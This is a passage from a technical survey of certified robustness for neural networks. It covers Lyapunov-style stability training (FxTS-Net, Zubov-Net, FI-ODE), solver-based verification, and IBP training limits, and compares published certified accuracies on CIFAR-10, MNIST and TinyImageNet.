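The first term dominates when $V$ is large and the second when it is small. The second term allows $V$ to reach zero. For example, if $dV/dt = -\sqrt V$, then $\sqrt V$ falls at a constant rate of one half, and $V$ drops from 1 to 0 in 2 units of time. In general, $V$ reaches zero no later than time $\mu\pi/(2\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2})$. With the paper's preferred settings (μ = 2, $\alpha_1$ = 10, $\alpha_2$ = 1), this is 0.993, just before the network makes its prediction.

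In FxTS-Net, $V$ is half the squared distance to a target state $h^*$, and Luo and colleagues require the supervised loss at the target to be zero. As in LyaNet, the training loss integrates violations of the stability condition along clean paths. By Theorem 3.1, if this loss is exactly zero, then for almost every training pair the state reaches $h^*$ by the deadline and stays there. Guaranteeing a correct prediction therefore requires both the stability loss along the path and the supervised loss at the target to be zero, but cross-entropy is not zero at any finite target.

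The algorithm approximates the target by starting from the network's final state, at $t = 1$, and taking three steps that lower the supervised loss. Each step is two thirds as long as the final state vector. With two classes and a linear output layer, all three steps point in the same direction, so the target always lies beyond the final state, at a distance of twice that state's length. Unless the final state is zero, the network can never reach the target, because the target moves with the final state. The stability loss then can't be zero, since that would require the network to reach the target by $t = 0.993$. Training on this loss can still be useful because it pushes the final state towards larger margins.

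Luo and colleagues recognise that zero loss on clean paths does not cover perturbed inputs, because a small perturbation may carry the path out of the region where the condition holds. Their training algorithm therefore adds random noise to the features extracted from each image and also penalises violations along the resulting paths. The training then covers more paths, but still only a finite sample of them.

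Their robustness theorem again uses the condition at perturbed states, and its proof contains a slip in the final step. The proof bounds $V$ by $(\gamma\nu)^\mu$, where ν grows with the size of the perturbation and γ is any number above 1, then uses the same expression to bound the distance to the target. But $V$ is half the squared distance, so the distance bound should be $\sqrt{2(\gamma\nu)^\mu}$. With μ = 2 and γν = 0.1, this is 0.141 instead of 0.01. Even the corrected bound limits only how far the output moves, so a certificate would also need a large enough margin at the target.

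In the experiments, FxTS-Net had the lowest error on clean CIFAR-10 images, 16.21% against 17.64% for the ordinary neural ODE. Under PGD at 8/255, their errors were 36.03% and 38.20%. LyaNet's error under PGD was 38.30%, so the 17-point advantage reported in its original paper did not reappear. LyaNet did keep an advantage over the neural ODE under a one-step attack, with 44.23% error against 49.86%.

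These results also raise doubts about the attacks. A many-step attack should cause at least as many errors as a single-step one, yet here PGD caused fewer. An undefended ResNet-18 had an error of only 37.58% at 8/255, and doubling the radius raised it to just 38.27%. In LyaNet's tests, an undefended ResNet-18 had an error of 76.44% at 8/255. The attack settings evidently affect the results far more than the choice between stability losses does.

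### Zubov-Net

The region of attraction of a resting state is the set of states from which the system eventually settles there. In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue that earlier methods impose stability on regions that don't match the classes. Their Zubov-Net gives each class $i$ its own resting state and a learned function $W_i$, which is 0 at that state and rises towards 1 away from it. The network predicts the class with the lowest $W_i$, so the same functions describe the stable regions and determine the prediction.

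The method uses a theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov. Under suitable conditions, the set where $W < 1$ is exactly the region of attraction if

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\Phi\,(1-W),$$

where Φ is a function that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. Zubov-Net's consistency loss takes the squared violation of this equation at the worst state in each class's region and adds up the results.

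Four of the paper's propositions assume that this loss is exactly zero. They conclude that the learned regions equal the true regions of attraction, that regions of different classes never overlap, and that a path which ends in the correct region was inside it all along. The fourth gives a certified radius for a correctly classified input:

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1 - W_y(h(0))}{L_\phi L_W}.$$

Here $h(0)$ is the starting state, and $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of $W_y$. A perturbation smaller than ε* can't move the starting state out of the correct region, and from there the dynamics lead to the correct prediction. Because the loss covers the worst state in the whole region, the propositions avoid LyaNet's problem with clean paths.

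Under the paper's definitions, however, the loss cannot be zero. The paper sets $W_i = 1 - e^{-\mathcal{V}_i}$, where $\mathcal{V}_i$ is the output of a neural network and therefore finite. Every $W_i$ is then below 1 at every state, so each class's region is the entire state space. With two or more classes, the regions overlap, which zero loss would rule out. The natural fix is to end each region at a cut-off below 1, which the algorithm that samples boundary points has to use anyway. Regions defined this way can be separate, and the argument for the certified radius still works if the cut-off replaces the 1 in the numerator.

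Training can't compute the worst state either, so it starts from states on the clean path and takes five gradient steps towards larger violations. This search is an attack on the consistency condition, and like any attack loss, the resulting loss can underestimate the true maximum but not overestimate it. The paper leaves the case of an approximately minimised loss to future work.

Zubov-Net averaged 57.12% accuracy over ten attack settings on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.95% for FxTS-Net and 50.19% for LyaNet. The results are very different under stronger attacks. The table shows accuracy at a radius of 16/255. Square is an attack that uses no gradients.

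| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LyaNet | 88.34% | 55.16% | 16.15% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29% | 59.37% | 24.91% | 6.84% |

An attack without gradients should not beat PGD by 34 points or more if the gradients PGD follows are informative. Adaptive solvers may be part of the reason PGD did worse, but they can't be the only reason, because an undefended ResNet-18, which has no solver, also kept 51.97% accuracy under the same PGD attack.

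Networks trained on attacks did better under AutoAttack, with accuracies between 12.25% and 25.13%. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES, one of these attack-based methods, raised the best accuracy to 25.81%, so the stability losses added 0.68 percentage points to the best result from attack-based training.

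## Does zero loss at sampled points prove the condition between them?

No, zero loss at a sampled state proves the condition only at that state. Extending the proof to nearby states also requires knowing by what margin the sample satisfies the condition and how fast the condition can change from one state to the next.

The stability condition has to hold at every state in a region, but training evaluates it at finitely many. Let $g$ be the quantity that must not be positive. In the LyaNet theory of Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, this is $dV/dt + \kappa V$. Suppose the state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and

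$$g(x) = 0.2\sin^2(10\pi x) - 0.01.$$

The function $g$ equals −0.01 at the eleven sampled points 0, 0.1, …, 1, so the hinge-type loss $\max(0, g)$ is zero at all of them. Halfway between neighbouring points, $g$ is 0.19. The condition $g \le 0$ fails on about 86% of the interval, even though the training loss is zero.

In FI-ODE, Huang and colleagues therefore certify in a separate stage after training. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) applies the same rule to neural certificates in general, which carry no guarantee until they are verified.

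### Slack and covering

The slack at a sample $x$, $s = -g(x)$, plays the same role as the margin in a Lipschitz certificate. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, it rises from $-s$ by at most $L_g$ per unit of distance, so the condition holds at every state within distance $s/L_g$ of $x$. If these neighbourhoods cover the whole region, the condition holds everywhere in it.

In the example, the steepest slope of $g$ is 6.28, so a slack of 0.01 guarantees the condition only within 0.0016 of a sample. If samples are 0.1 apart, the guarantee must extend 0.05 from each one, which requires a slack of 0.314.

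The loss $\max(0, g)$ is zero even when $g$ is exactly zero. The sample then has no slack, so the condition isn't guaranteed at any distance around it. With $\max(0, g+s)$ instead, zero loss means that every sample has a slack of at least $s$. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add margins of this kind because they train on finitely many states. They keep a network only if its loss without the margins is exactly zero on the samples, and they still run a verifier on it afterwards. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), the required slack depends on the grid. The Lyapunov function has to fall by more than $L\tau$ at each grid point, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant and $\tau$ is the grid resolution.

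The difficulty is the number of samples. Covering a cube of side 1 with boxes of half-width 0.05 takes ten boxes along each side, so $10^n$ boxes in $n$ dimensions.

| Dimensions | Boxes in the cube | Boxes touching its surface | Distance from a box's centre to its corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 36 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 488 | 0.087 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 737,856 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 8,926,258,176 | 0.158 |

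Halving the half-width multiplies the number of boxes by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. The slack in the last column also grows with dimension if $L_g$ refers to straight-line distance, because it has to cover the distance to the corners of each box. Ten dimensions then need more than twice the slack of two at the same half-width. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a general bound with the same exponential growth, in which $(2D/\epsilon)^d$ samples are enough to put every point of a $d$-dimensional region within $\epsilon$ of a sample, where $D$ measures the region's size.

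### How FI-ODE certifies a boundary

FI-ODE imposes a weaker condition than LyaNet. It aims for forward invariance, which means that a path can enter a chosen set of states but never leave it. By Nagumo's theorem, it is enough that the velocity never points outwards at any boundary point. If the set consists of all states where a Lyapunov function $V$ is at most $c$, the condition is that $dV/dt \le 0$ wherever $V = c$, while $V$ may rise where $V < c$. The conclusion is also weaker, because the path stays in the set but need not converge.

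At the resolution in the table, checking only the boundary reduces the work by half in three dimensions but by only 11% in ten. In high dimensions, the main benefit is that the network has fewer constraints to satisfy.

Huang and colleagues apply the method to two problems. One is a controller for a segway, whose state consists of its tilt, its speed and the rate at which it tilts. Here $V = \eta^\top P\eta$, where training adjusts the matrix $P$ along with the controller, so the safe set is an ellipsoid around the upright position. The other problem is image classification. The state is a list of ten numbers that act as class probabilities, and

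$$V_y(\eta) = 1 - \big(\eta_y - \max_{i\ne y}\eta_i\big),$$

so the boundary $V_y = 1$ consists of the states where the correct class ties for first place. Every image starts at the state with ten equal probabilities, which lies on this boundary. If the velocity strictly lowers $V_y$ there and at every other boundary state, the path moves into the correct region and cannot leave.

A finite grid can't cover the boundary for ordinary scores, because that boundary extends to infinity. The network therefore contains a small optimisation step that replaces each velocity with the closest one that keeps the ten numbers nonnegative and their sum equal to 1.

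The method has four steps:

1. **Train where the certificate needs it.** LyaNet's Monte Carlo algorithm spreads its samples over the whole region. FI-ODE samples the boundary of the segway's ellipsoid, which moves as $P$ changes. For images, it starts with samples from the whole region and gradually concentrates them in the part where the correct class leads.
2. **Leave slack for perturbations.** For input changes of size up to $\bar\epsilon$, the condition tightens to $dV/dt \le -\bar\epsilon L_V L_f$, where $L_V$ and $L_f$ are the two Lipschitz constants whose product is $L$ in LyaNet's robustness theorem. In the image network, $L_V = \sqrt2$ and $L_f = 1$, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 uses up a slack of 0.2.
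3. **Build a grid that provably covers the boundary.** Random samples can leave holes. For the ellipsoid, FI-ODE lays a regular grid of spacing $r$ over the surrounding space and keeps the points close to the boundary. A boundary point is at most $\sqrt n\,r/2$ from its nearest grid point, and moving that far changes $\sqrt V$ by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_1}\sqrt n\,r/2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$. Keeping every grid point whose $\sqrt V$ is within that amount of $\sqrt c$ therefore leaves no holes. For images, the grid consists of the boundary states whose coordinates are all multiples of $1/N$.
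4. **Verify each neighbourhood.** A Lipschitz bound does this fastest. Where it is too loose, FI-ODE uses CROWN, a verifier that encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. CROWN can't handle the optimisation step, so Huang and colleagues derived interval bounds for that part, in the manner of IBP.

### Certified results on the segway and on images

The segway's physical equations contain eleven constants, and the robust certificate must hold when each is off by up to 2%. An attack chose 1,000 starting states, and the table shows how many led to paths that stayed in the safe set.

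| Training | Stayed inside, normal constants | Stayed inside, attacked constants | Certificate, normal constants | Certificate, all constants within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.0% | 50.4% | no | no |
| LyaNet | 90.2% | 52.6% | no | no |
| LyaNet with boundary samples | 100% | 68.9% | yes | no |
| LyaNet with adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | yes | no |
| Both (FI-ODE) | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |

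In every case without a certificate, some path did escape, so loose bounds caused none of these failures. Moving LyaNet's samples to the boundary was enough to get a certificate with normal constants, and it raised training time only from 1.5 to 3.3 seconds.

Verification took 3.1 seconds with normal constants and 3,285 seconds for the robust certificate. The robust check used a state grid with half the spacing, then halved the spacing again around states that failed. It also had to cover the constants' possible values. A single interval was enough for each of seven constants, but the spacings for the other four imply 128 combinations, rising to 1,024 in the finer second pass.

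On CIFAR-10 test images, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 was 42.27%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.45%. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 95.75% at a radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. A competing method had certified 99 of 100 MNIST images at radius 0.1, but required too much computation to run on all 10,000.

The number of certificates depends heavily on the grid, as these results for CIFAR-10 show.

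| $N$ | Grid points | Neighbourhood check | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 367,000 | Lipschitz | 1.03 s | 0% |
| 30 | 5.5 million | Lipschitz | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| 40 | 41.3 million | Lipschitz | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| 40 | 41.3 million | CROWN | 240 s | 42.27% |

Doubling $N$ from 20 to 40 halves the distance each point has to cover, and so halves the slack the grid needs. This raised certified accuracy from zero to a third of the test set, but required 113 times as many points.

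The Lipschitz constant matters just as much. When Huang and colleagues combined LyaNet with the new sampling scheme without restricting the constant, the network withstood more attacks than FI-ODE's (74.81% accuracy), but its certified accuracy was 0%. Restricting the constant without the new sampling gave a certified accuracy of 41.43%, so on images the new sampling added less than one percentage point.

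### Searching for counterexamples with a solver

Instead of covering a region with a grid fixed in advance, a solver can look for states that violate the condition. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use this approach to learn a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. The function must be zero at a target state, and at every other state in the region it must be positive and falling. Their algorithm alternates between two programs:

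- The learner adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function to reduce violations on a set of sampled states, 500 or 1,000 at the start.
- The falsifier passes the negated condition to dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, and asks whether any state in the region satisfies it. If dReal returns a state, that state joins the training set and the learner resumes. If dReal proves that there is none, the algorithm stops.

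dReal's errors go in only one direction. When it answers that the formula has no solution, no state in the region violates the condition. When it returns a state, that state may only come close to a violation, because dReal solves a slightly loosened version of the formula. A spurious counterexample costs some extra training but doesn't undermine the final proof.

The proof leaves out a small ball around the target state, where the slack vanishes. For example, if $V = x^2$ and the velocity is $-x$, then $dV/dt = -2x^2$. The slack is 0.02 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.0002 at $x = 0.01$, and no finite set of boxes with positive slack reaches the target. Chang and colleagues regard disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. By their definition, its radius is 0.1 or 0.2 in the reported runs, although for one robot the whole verified region has a radius of only 0.5. The solver proves that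 a path starting in a suitable level set of $V$ stays there and keeps losing $V$ until it reaches the ball. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the states near the target with a separate argument and uses the solver only for the rest. FI-ODE avoids the problem because its boundary lies away from the resting state.

The learner and falsifier are not guaranteed to finish, since each round of training can create new violations. FI-ODE's check always finishes because its grid is finite, but where its bounds are inconclusive, it has to refine the grid or leave the condition unproven there.

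*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) replaces the solver with PGD during training, which takes less compute but weakens the conclusion. PGD can find useful training states, but like any attack it can miss violations, so a separate program has to prove the condition.

### How the checks scale

Finding a violation, or proving that there is none, is NP-hard. Chang and colleagues report that their solver, dReal, took 0.6 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables and 458 seconds for a two-link robot with four. For the robot and for a model of a hovering aircraft, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so those two proofs apply only to the relaxed conditions.

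Wei and colleagues compared dReal with their own verifier on a harder version of the problem, in which $V$ must fall despite bounded disturbances. The table gives the time needed to check this condition for two-layer Lyapunov networks.

| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 s, with two of four runs over 1 h | 0.71 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | 13 s |
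| Quadrotor drone in a plane | 6 | over 6 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

Their verifier applies branch and bound to boxes of states, so it spends little time where the slack is large. It also uses slopes to reduce the computation each proof needs. A Lipschitz bound on a box whose corners are at distance $d$ from the centre can be off by $L_g d$. If the verifier computes the exact slope at the centre, only the curvature remains uncertain, and the error is at most a multiple of $d^2$. Halving $d$ then divides the error bound by four instead of two.

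In the worst case, the number of boxes grows like $(1/\delta)^{n/2}$ instead of $(1/\delta)^n$, where n is the number of state variables and δ is the tolerance. With eight state variables, a tolerance ten times as strict can multiply the number of boxes by 10,000 instead of 100 million. The growth is still exponential in n, as the last rows of the table suggest. The tolerance also weakens some of the proofs. The program can report success once it has computed the minimum slack to within δ and found no violation, so the condition might still fail by up to δ.

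Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, use interval arithmetic to bound the velocity over each whole face of a flat-faced safe set, so they don't need samples. The training loss is a hinge loss on these bounds with a small margin. When it reaches zero, the velocity provably points inwards everywhere on the boundary, so this is a certified loss.

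The number of faces can grow linearly with the number of state variables instead of exponentially. Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a certified controller for a line of 28 vehicles, with 56 state variables and 168 faces, in about 25 minutes. On the segway, their method took 150 seconds, while FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds. However, the set it certified had only about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's set. They attribute this to fixing the set's shape in advance, whereas FI-ODE adjusts the shape during training.

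## Can a network reach zero certified error on real training data?

A network with zero certified error exists for any training set in which perturbation balls with different labels do not overlap. The CIFAR-10 images that researchers have checked meet this condition at the usual radii. Finding such a network by training is much harder. A convergence theorem for IBP training applies only at very small radii, and the best published CIFAR-10 networks leave 35% of test images without a certificate at ε = 2/255 and about 60% at 8/255.

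### Which training sets allow it

Zero certified error is impossible if balls with different labels overlap. If no such balls overlap or touch, some continuous function classifies all of them correctly. It isn't obvious that IBP could certify a network that computes this function, since IBP can fail to certify networks that are robust.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that a suitable network always exists. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which, on every box of inputs in the region, the lower and upper ends of IBP's output interval are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum there. Older approximation theorems guarantee only that the network is close to the function at each input. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so their theorem covers the usual perturbations.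 If the target function gives the correct class a score of 1 and every other class 0 on each training ball, any δ below 1/2 lets IBP prove that all the margins are positive.

The construction matters, because IBP can be loose on one network and exact on another with the same scores, as in the earlier two-unit example. Baader and colleagues build their network from local bumps, which equal 1 on a box and fall quickly to 0 outside it. For a finite training set, a simpler bump is enough. If a training example's ball runs from $\ell_i$ to $u_i$ in coordinate $i$, let

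$$\varphi(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - k\sum_i \big[\text{ReLU}(x_i - u_i) + \text{ReLU}(\ell_i - x_i)\big]\Big).$$

On the example's own ball every inner ReLU is zero, so IBP gives exactly 1. If every ball with a different label is at least $g$ away in some coordinate, then with $k = 1/g$ IBP gives exactly 0 on those balls. If each class's score is the sum of its examples' bumps, IBP then proves a margin of at least 1 on every training ball, and the certified hinge loss is exactly zero.

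For CIFAR-10, this construction takes 2 × 3,072 + 1 = 6,145 ReLUs per image, or 307 million for the 50,000 training images. The resulting network has no practical use because any new image that isn't very close to a training ball gets a score of zero for all ten classes.

Theory suggests that robust networks have to be large. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that, under conditions on the data distribution, a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisily labelled examples in $d$ dimensions has a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Keeping this constant moderate therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10, while fitting the labels without robustness takes only about $n$. This is not strictly a minimum size for zero certified training error, because a network can be flat inside the perturbation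 balls around training examples and steep between them.

### Overlapping balls in real datasets

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, calculate what overlapping balls cost. For a two-class problem, let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives the correct class anywhere in the ball of example $v$. If the balls of $u$ and $v$ overlap and their labels differ, then $q_u + q_v \le 1$, because the two probabilities at a shared input add up to 1. The lowest possible average worst-case cross-entropy is therefore the solution of

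$$\min_q \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_v \ln q_v \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le q_v \le 1 \text{ and } q_u + q_v \le 1 \text{ for every overlapping pair}.$$

They prove that some classifier attains this minimum. It need not be a neural network of any particular size.

As an example, suppose a training set has four examples and the ball of one overlaps the balls of the other three, which all have the opposite label. The best choice is $q = 1/4$ for the first example and $q = 3/4$ for the others. The average cross-entropy is then 0.562, and at least one example in four must be wrong somewhere in its ball. If no balls overlap, every $q_v$ can be 1 and the minimum is zero. (A softmax output can approach a probability of 1 but not reach it.)

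Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum for pairs of classes with 5,000 training images each. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 7), it stays at zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 4.0. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, so at the usual radii no ball around a cat image overlaps one around a horse image. For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, the minimum stays at zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 3.0. This is just enough to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, which fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8. A full guarantee for CIFAR-10 would need the same check for all 45 pairs of classes.

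Trained networks fall short of these minimums even on their own training data. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples for a two-class Fashion-MNIST task with an ℓ2 radius of 5.0, where many balls overlap. The lowest possible loss was 0.401, and the network's loss under AutoAttack was 0.451. A much deeper network reduced this to 0.42. Attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the true gaps are at least this large. On CIFAR-10 the gap was far larger, even at moderate radii. On Fashion-MNIST, the ResNet-18's loss on test images was also 0.451, so the network hadn't overfitted and the difficulty lay in fitting the training data robustly.

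### Bayes error limits test accuracy more than training accuracy

Some images are ambiguous even to a perfect classifier. A blurred photograph of an animal from behind might show a cat or a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a data distribution, and it is positive when the same input can come from more than one class.

Requiring robustness can raise this minimum. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and another over the interval from 1.1 to 2.1. A threshold at 1.05 separates them perfectly, so the Bayes error is zero. But perturbations of up to 0.1 can move some inputs near the gap across the boundary wherever it is placed, so no classifier can get its robust error below 5%.

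This may not be visible in a small training set from the same distribution. With ten random points from each class, there is a 72% chance that no two balls with different labels overlap, which makes zero robust training error possible. With 100 points from each class, the chance falls below 0.1%. Bhagoji and colleagues found the same pattern in real images, where the lowest possible loss rose as they included more samples. In their experiments with artificial data, the gap between the lowest possible loss on a sample and on the whole distribution grew with the number of dimensions.

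Zhang and Sun (2024) estimate the effect for real datasets in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They argue that requiring robustness effectively blurs the data distribution over the perturbation ball, which increases the overlap between classes. They calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 and compare it with a best published result of 62.84%. That result is SABR's figure at ε = 2/255, so the limit appears to refer to that radius.

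If so, later results cast some doubt on the estimate. Certified accuracy has since risen to 65.08%, still below the limit. But a Bayes-error limit applies to every classifier, whether or not its robustness can be certified. De Palma reports a network trained on attacks that keeps 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. Either AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for about 6% of the test images or the limit is too low. Bayes error is hard to estimate because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs.

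Even a correct limit of this kind would not rule out zero certified error on the training set. Each training image has one label, so ambiguity prevents zero error only where the balls around images with different labels overlap.

### What the IBP convergence theorem proves

The existence of a suitable network doesn't mean that training will find it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the first proof that IBP training can reach zero certified error on its training set. The theorem covers networks with two classes and one hidden layer:

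$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\text{ReLU}(w_r^\top x).$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_r$, which start at random values, while the output weights $a_r$ keep their random initial values of 1 or −1. The loss is logistic (cross-entropy for two classes) and is computed from the IBP bounds. The proof replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps.

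The data must satisfy a stricter condition than non-overlapping balls. No perturbed version of one training example may be a multiple of a perturbed version of another. The condition is needed because this network has no constant terms, so it assigns the same class to an input and a brighter copy of it.

The proof tracks the IBP bounds on the margins during training. A matrix $H$ measures how much raising one example's bound also raises or lowers the others. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above a positive number, training can always lower the total loss. With high probability, $H$ has this property at the random starting weights and keeps it while each weight vector stays close to its start. Each vector has to move only a little in a wide network, so if the network is wide enough, training finishes before the property is lost.

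Training is finished when the loss, summed over all $n$ examples, falls below ln 2, which is enough to certify every example. The theorem therefore proves that certified error reaches zero in finite time, while the loss is still positive. It does not show that the loss itself reaches zero, which is impossible for logistic loss.

Wang and colleagues also state that the loss falls exponentially, but this can't continue once the loss is small. The slope of logistic loss then shrinks in proportion to the loss, and with a single training example the loss falls like $1/t$, as it does for the linear classifiers studied by Soudry and colleagues. The main conclusion still holds, because the loss only has to reach ln 2. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected $H$ at the start. As long as the total loss is at least ln 2 and the eigenvalue condition holds, the loss falls at a rate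 of at least $\lambda_0/(8n)$. Training takes longer at this rate, so the limits on the width and on ε need to be somewhat stricter.

These limits on width and ε are far from practical. For ordinary training, with ε = 0, the required width grows like $n^8 d^3$. For IBP training, the permitted ε shrinks at least as fast as $1/(d^{2.5}n^4)$. (The printed theorem has $n^3$, but the inequality in the proof gives $n^4$.) With $n = 10{,}000$ MNIST images of $d = 784$ pixels, $d^{2.5}n^4$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$, so the theorem does not apply at a radius anywhere near 0.1.

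### Why extra width doesn't help at larger radii

In the theory of ordinary training, a wide enough network can always reach zero training loss. The IBP theorem holds only for ε below a certain limit, and widening the network doesn't remove that limit because the bounds at initialization get looser as width grows.

On MNIST, with the theorem's random starting weights, the absolute values of the 784 weights into a hidden unit add up to about 626, so a perturbation of size ε = 0.04 can move the unit's input by about 25 in either direction. IBP computes the margin bound as if every unit counting against the correct class rose by this much and every unit in its favour fell. Half of the $m$ units count against the correct class, so the bound starts near $-25\sqrt m/2$, which is −560 for 2,000 units and −3,500 for 80,000.

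Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training networks with one hidden layer to tell the digit 2 from the digit 5. They trained for 70 passes through the data, keeping ε fixed throughout. At ε = 0.04, the certified error on the training set was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden units, the most that fit in their graphics processor's memory. At larger radii, training got stuck at an error close to the 50% expected from guessing.

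Gowal and colleagues, using a deeper network and raising ε gradually, certified nearly all test images of all ten digits at a radius of 0.1, so the digits themselves are not the obstacle.

Depth can matter even with perfect training. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for every radius α below 1, there is a set of points whose balls no network with one hidden layer, however wide, can all classify correctly in a way that interval arithmetic can prove. The set has on the order of 1/α points at a distance of 2 from each other, so their balls don't overlap. The bump network above avoids this limit because it has two hidden layers.

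### How much accuracy interval bounds take away

Practical networks are deeper than the theorem allows, and their training raises ε gradually, but their intervals still have to stay narrow. This constraint acts as strong regularisation, which restricts the functions that training can learn.

De Palma measured the effect by comparing pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. One network in each pair was trained only on attacks, and the other with CC-Dist, which combines attacks with IBP bounds and trains the network's internal features to be closer to those of the first. The table shows accuracy on test images, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500.

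| Benchmark | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | attacks only | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | attacks only | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | attacks only | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, making the network certifiable reduced clean accuracy by 23 percentage points but accuracy under attack by only 5.

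Baader and colleagues proved that for any network that performs well, there is another that is just as accurate and that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the first. They conclude that if training fails to find this second network, either the network being trained is too small or the optimiser has failed. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, because the certifiable counterpart of a seven-layer network may be much larger.

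At 8/255, a better verifier would reduce certified error only slightly. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, produced a network with 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could certify at most another 0.85% of the test images. On the remaining 63%, the network misclassifies either the clean image or an adversarial example that AutoAttack found. At 2/255, the two accuracies differ by 3.31 percentage points.

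Giving the IBP term less weight relaxes the restriction. When AD-CERT reduced this weight on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network verifiable. The best setting is therefore a compromise that leaves the loss well above its theoretical minimum.

AD-CERT's loss cannot reach zero. The term that compares the network with its robust teacher is smallest at finite margins. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a competitor 0.05, the ideal margin is ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.89. Larger proven margins keep lowering the IBP term, but margins above the ideal raise the teacher term, so the sum of the two has a positive minimum.

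### Certified error on training sets

Certified accuracy on test images doesn't determine whether a network has reached zero certified error on its training set. The bump network, for example, has a perfect score on the training set but fails on almost everything else. In principle, a network with 36% certified accuracy on test images could be certified on every training image.

Few experiments measure certified error directly on training data. Wang and colleagues did so for two MNIST digits. The hinge-loss count for the ℓ∞-distance network of Zhang and colleagues also comes from training images, but that loss required a much larger margin than a certificate does. The main comparisons from 2026 report certified accuracy on held-out images.

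Indirect evidence suggests that current methods stay well above zero certified training error on CIFAR-10. If a network could make both the attack loss and the certified loss tiny at every training image, changing the balance between them would make little difference. In practice, this balance strongly affects both clean and certified accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that their networks had trouble fitting the training data robustly. Neither observation gives a figure for the certified training error of a current CIFAR-10 network.

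### The best current results on test images

The next table lists the strongest results on test images, all for ℓ∞ perturbations. "Retuned" marks networks from the re-evaluation by Kaulen and colleagues. SortNet, from 2022, has an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the others are ReLU networks.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
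| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| | IBP, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% |
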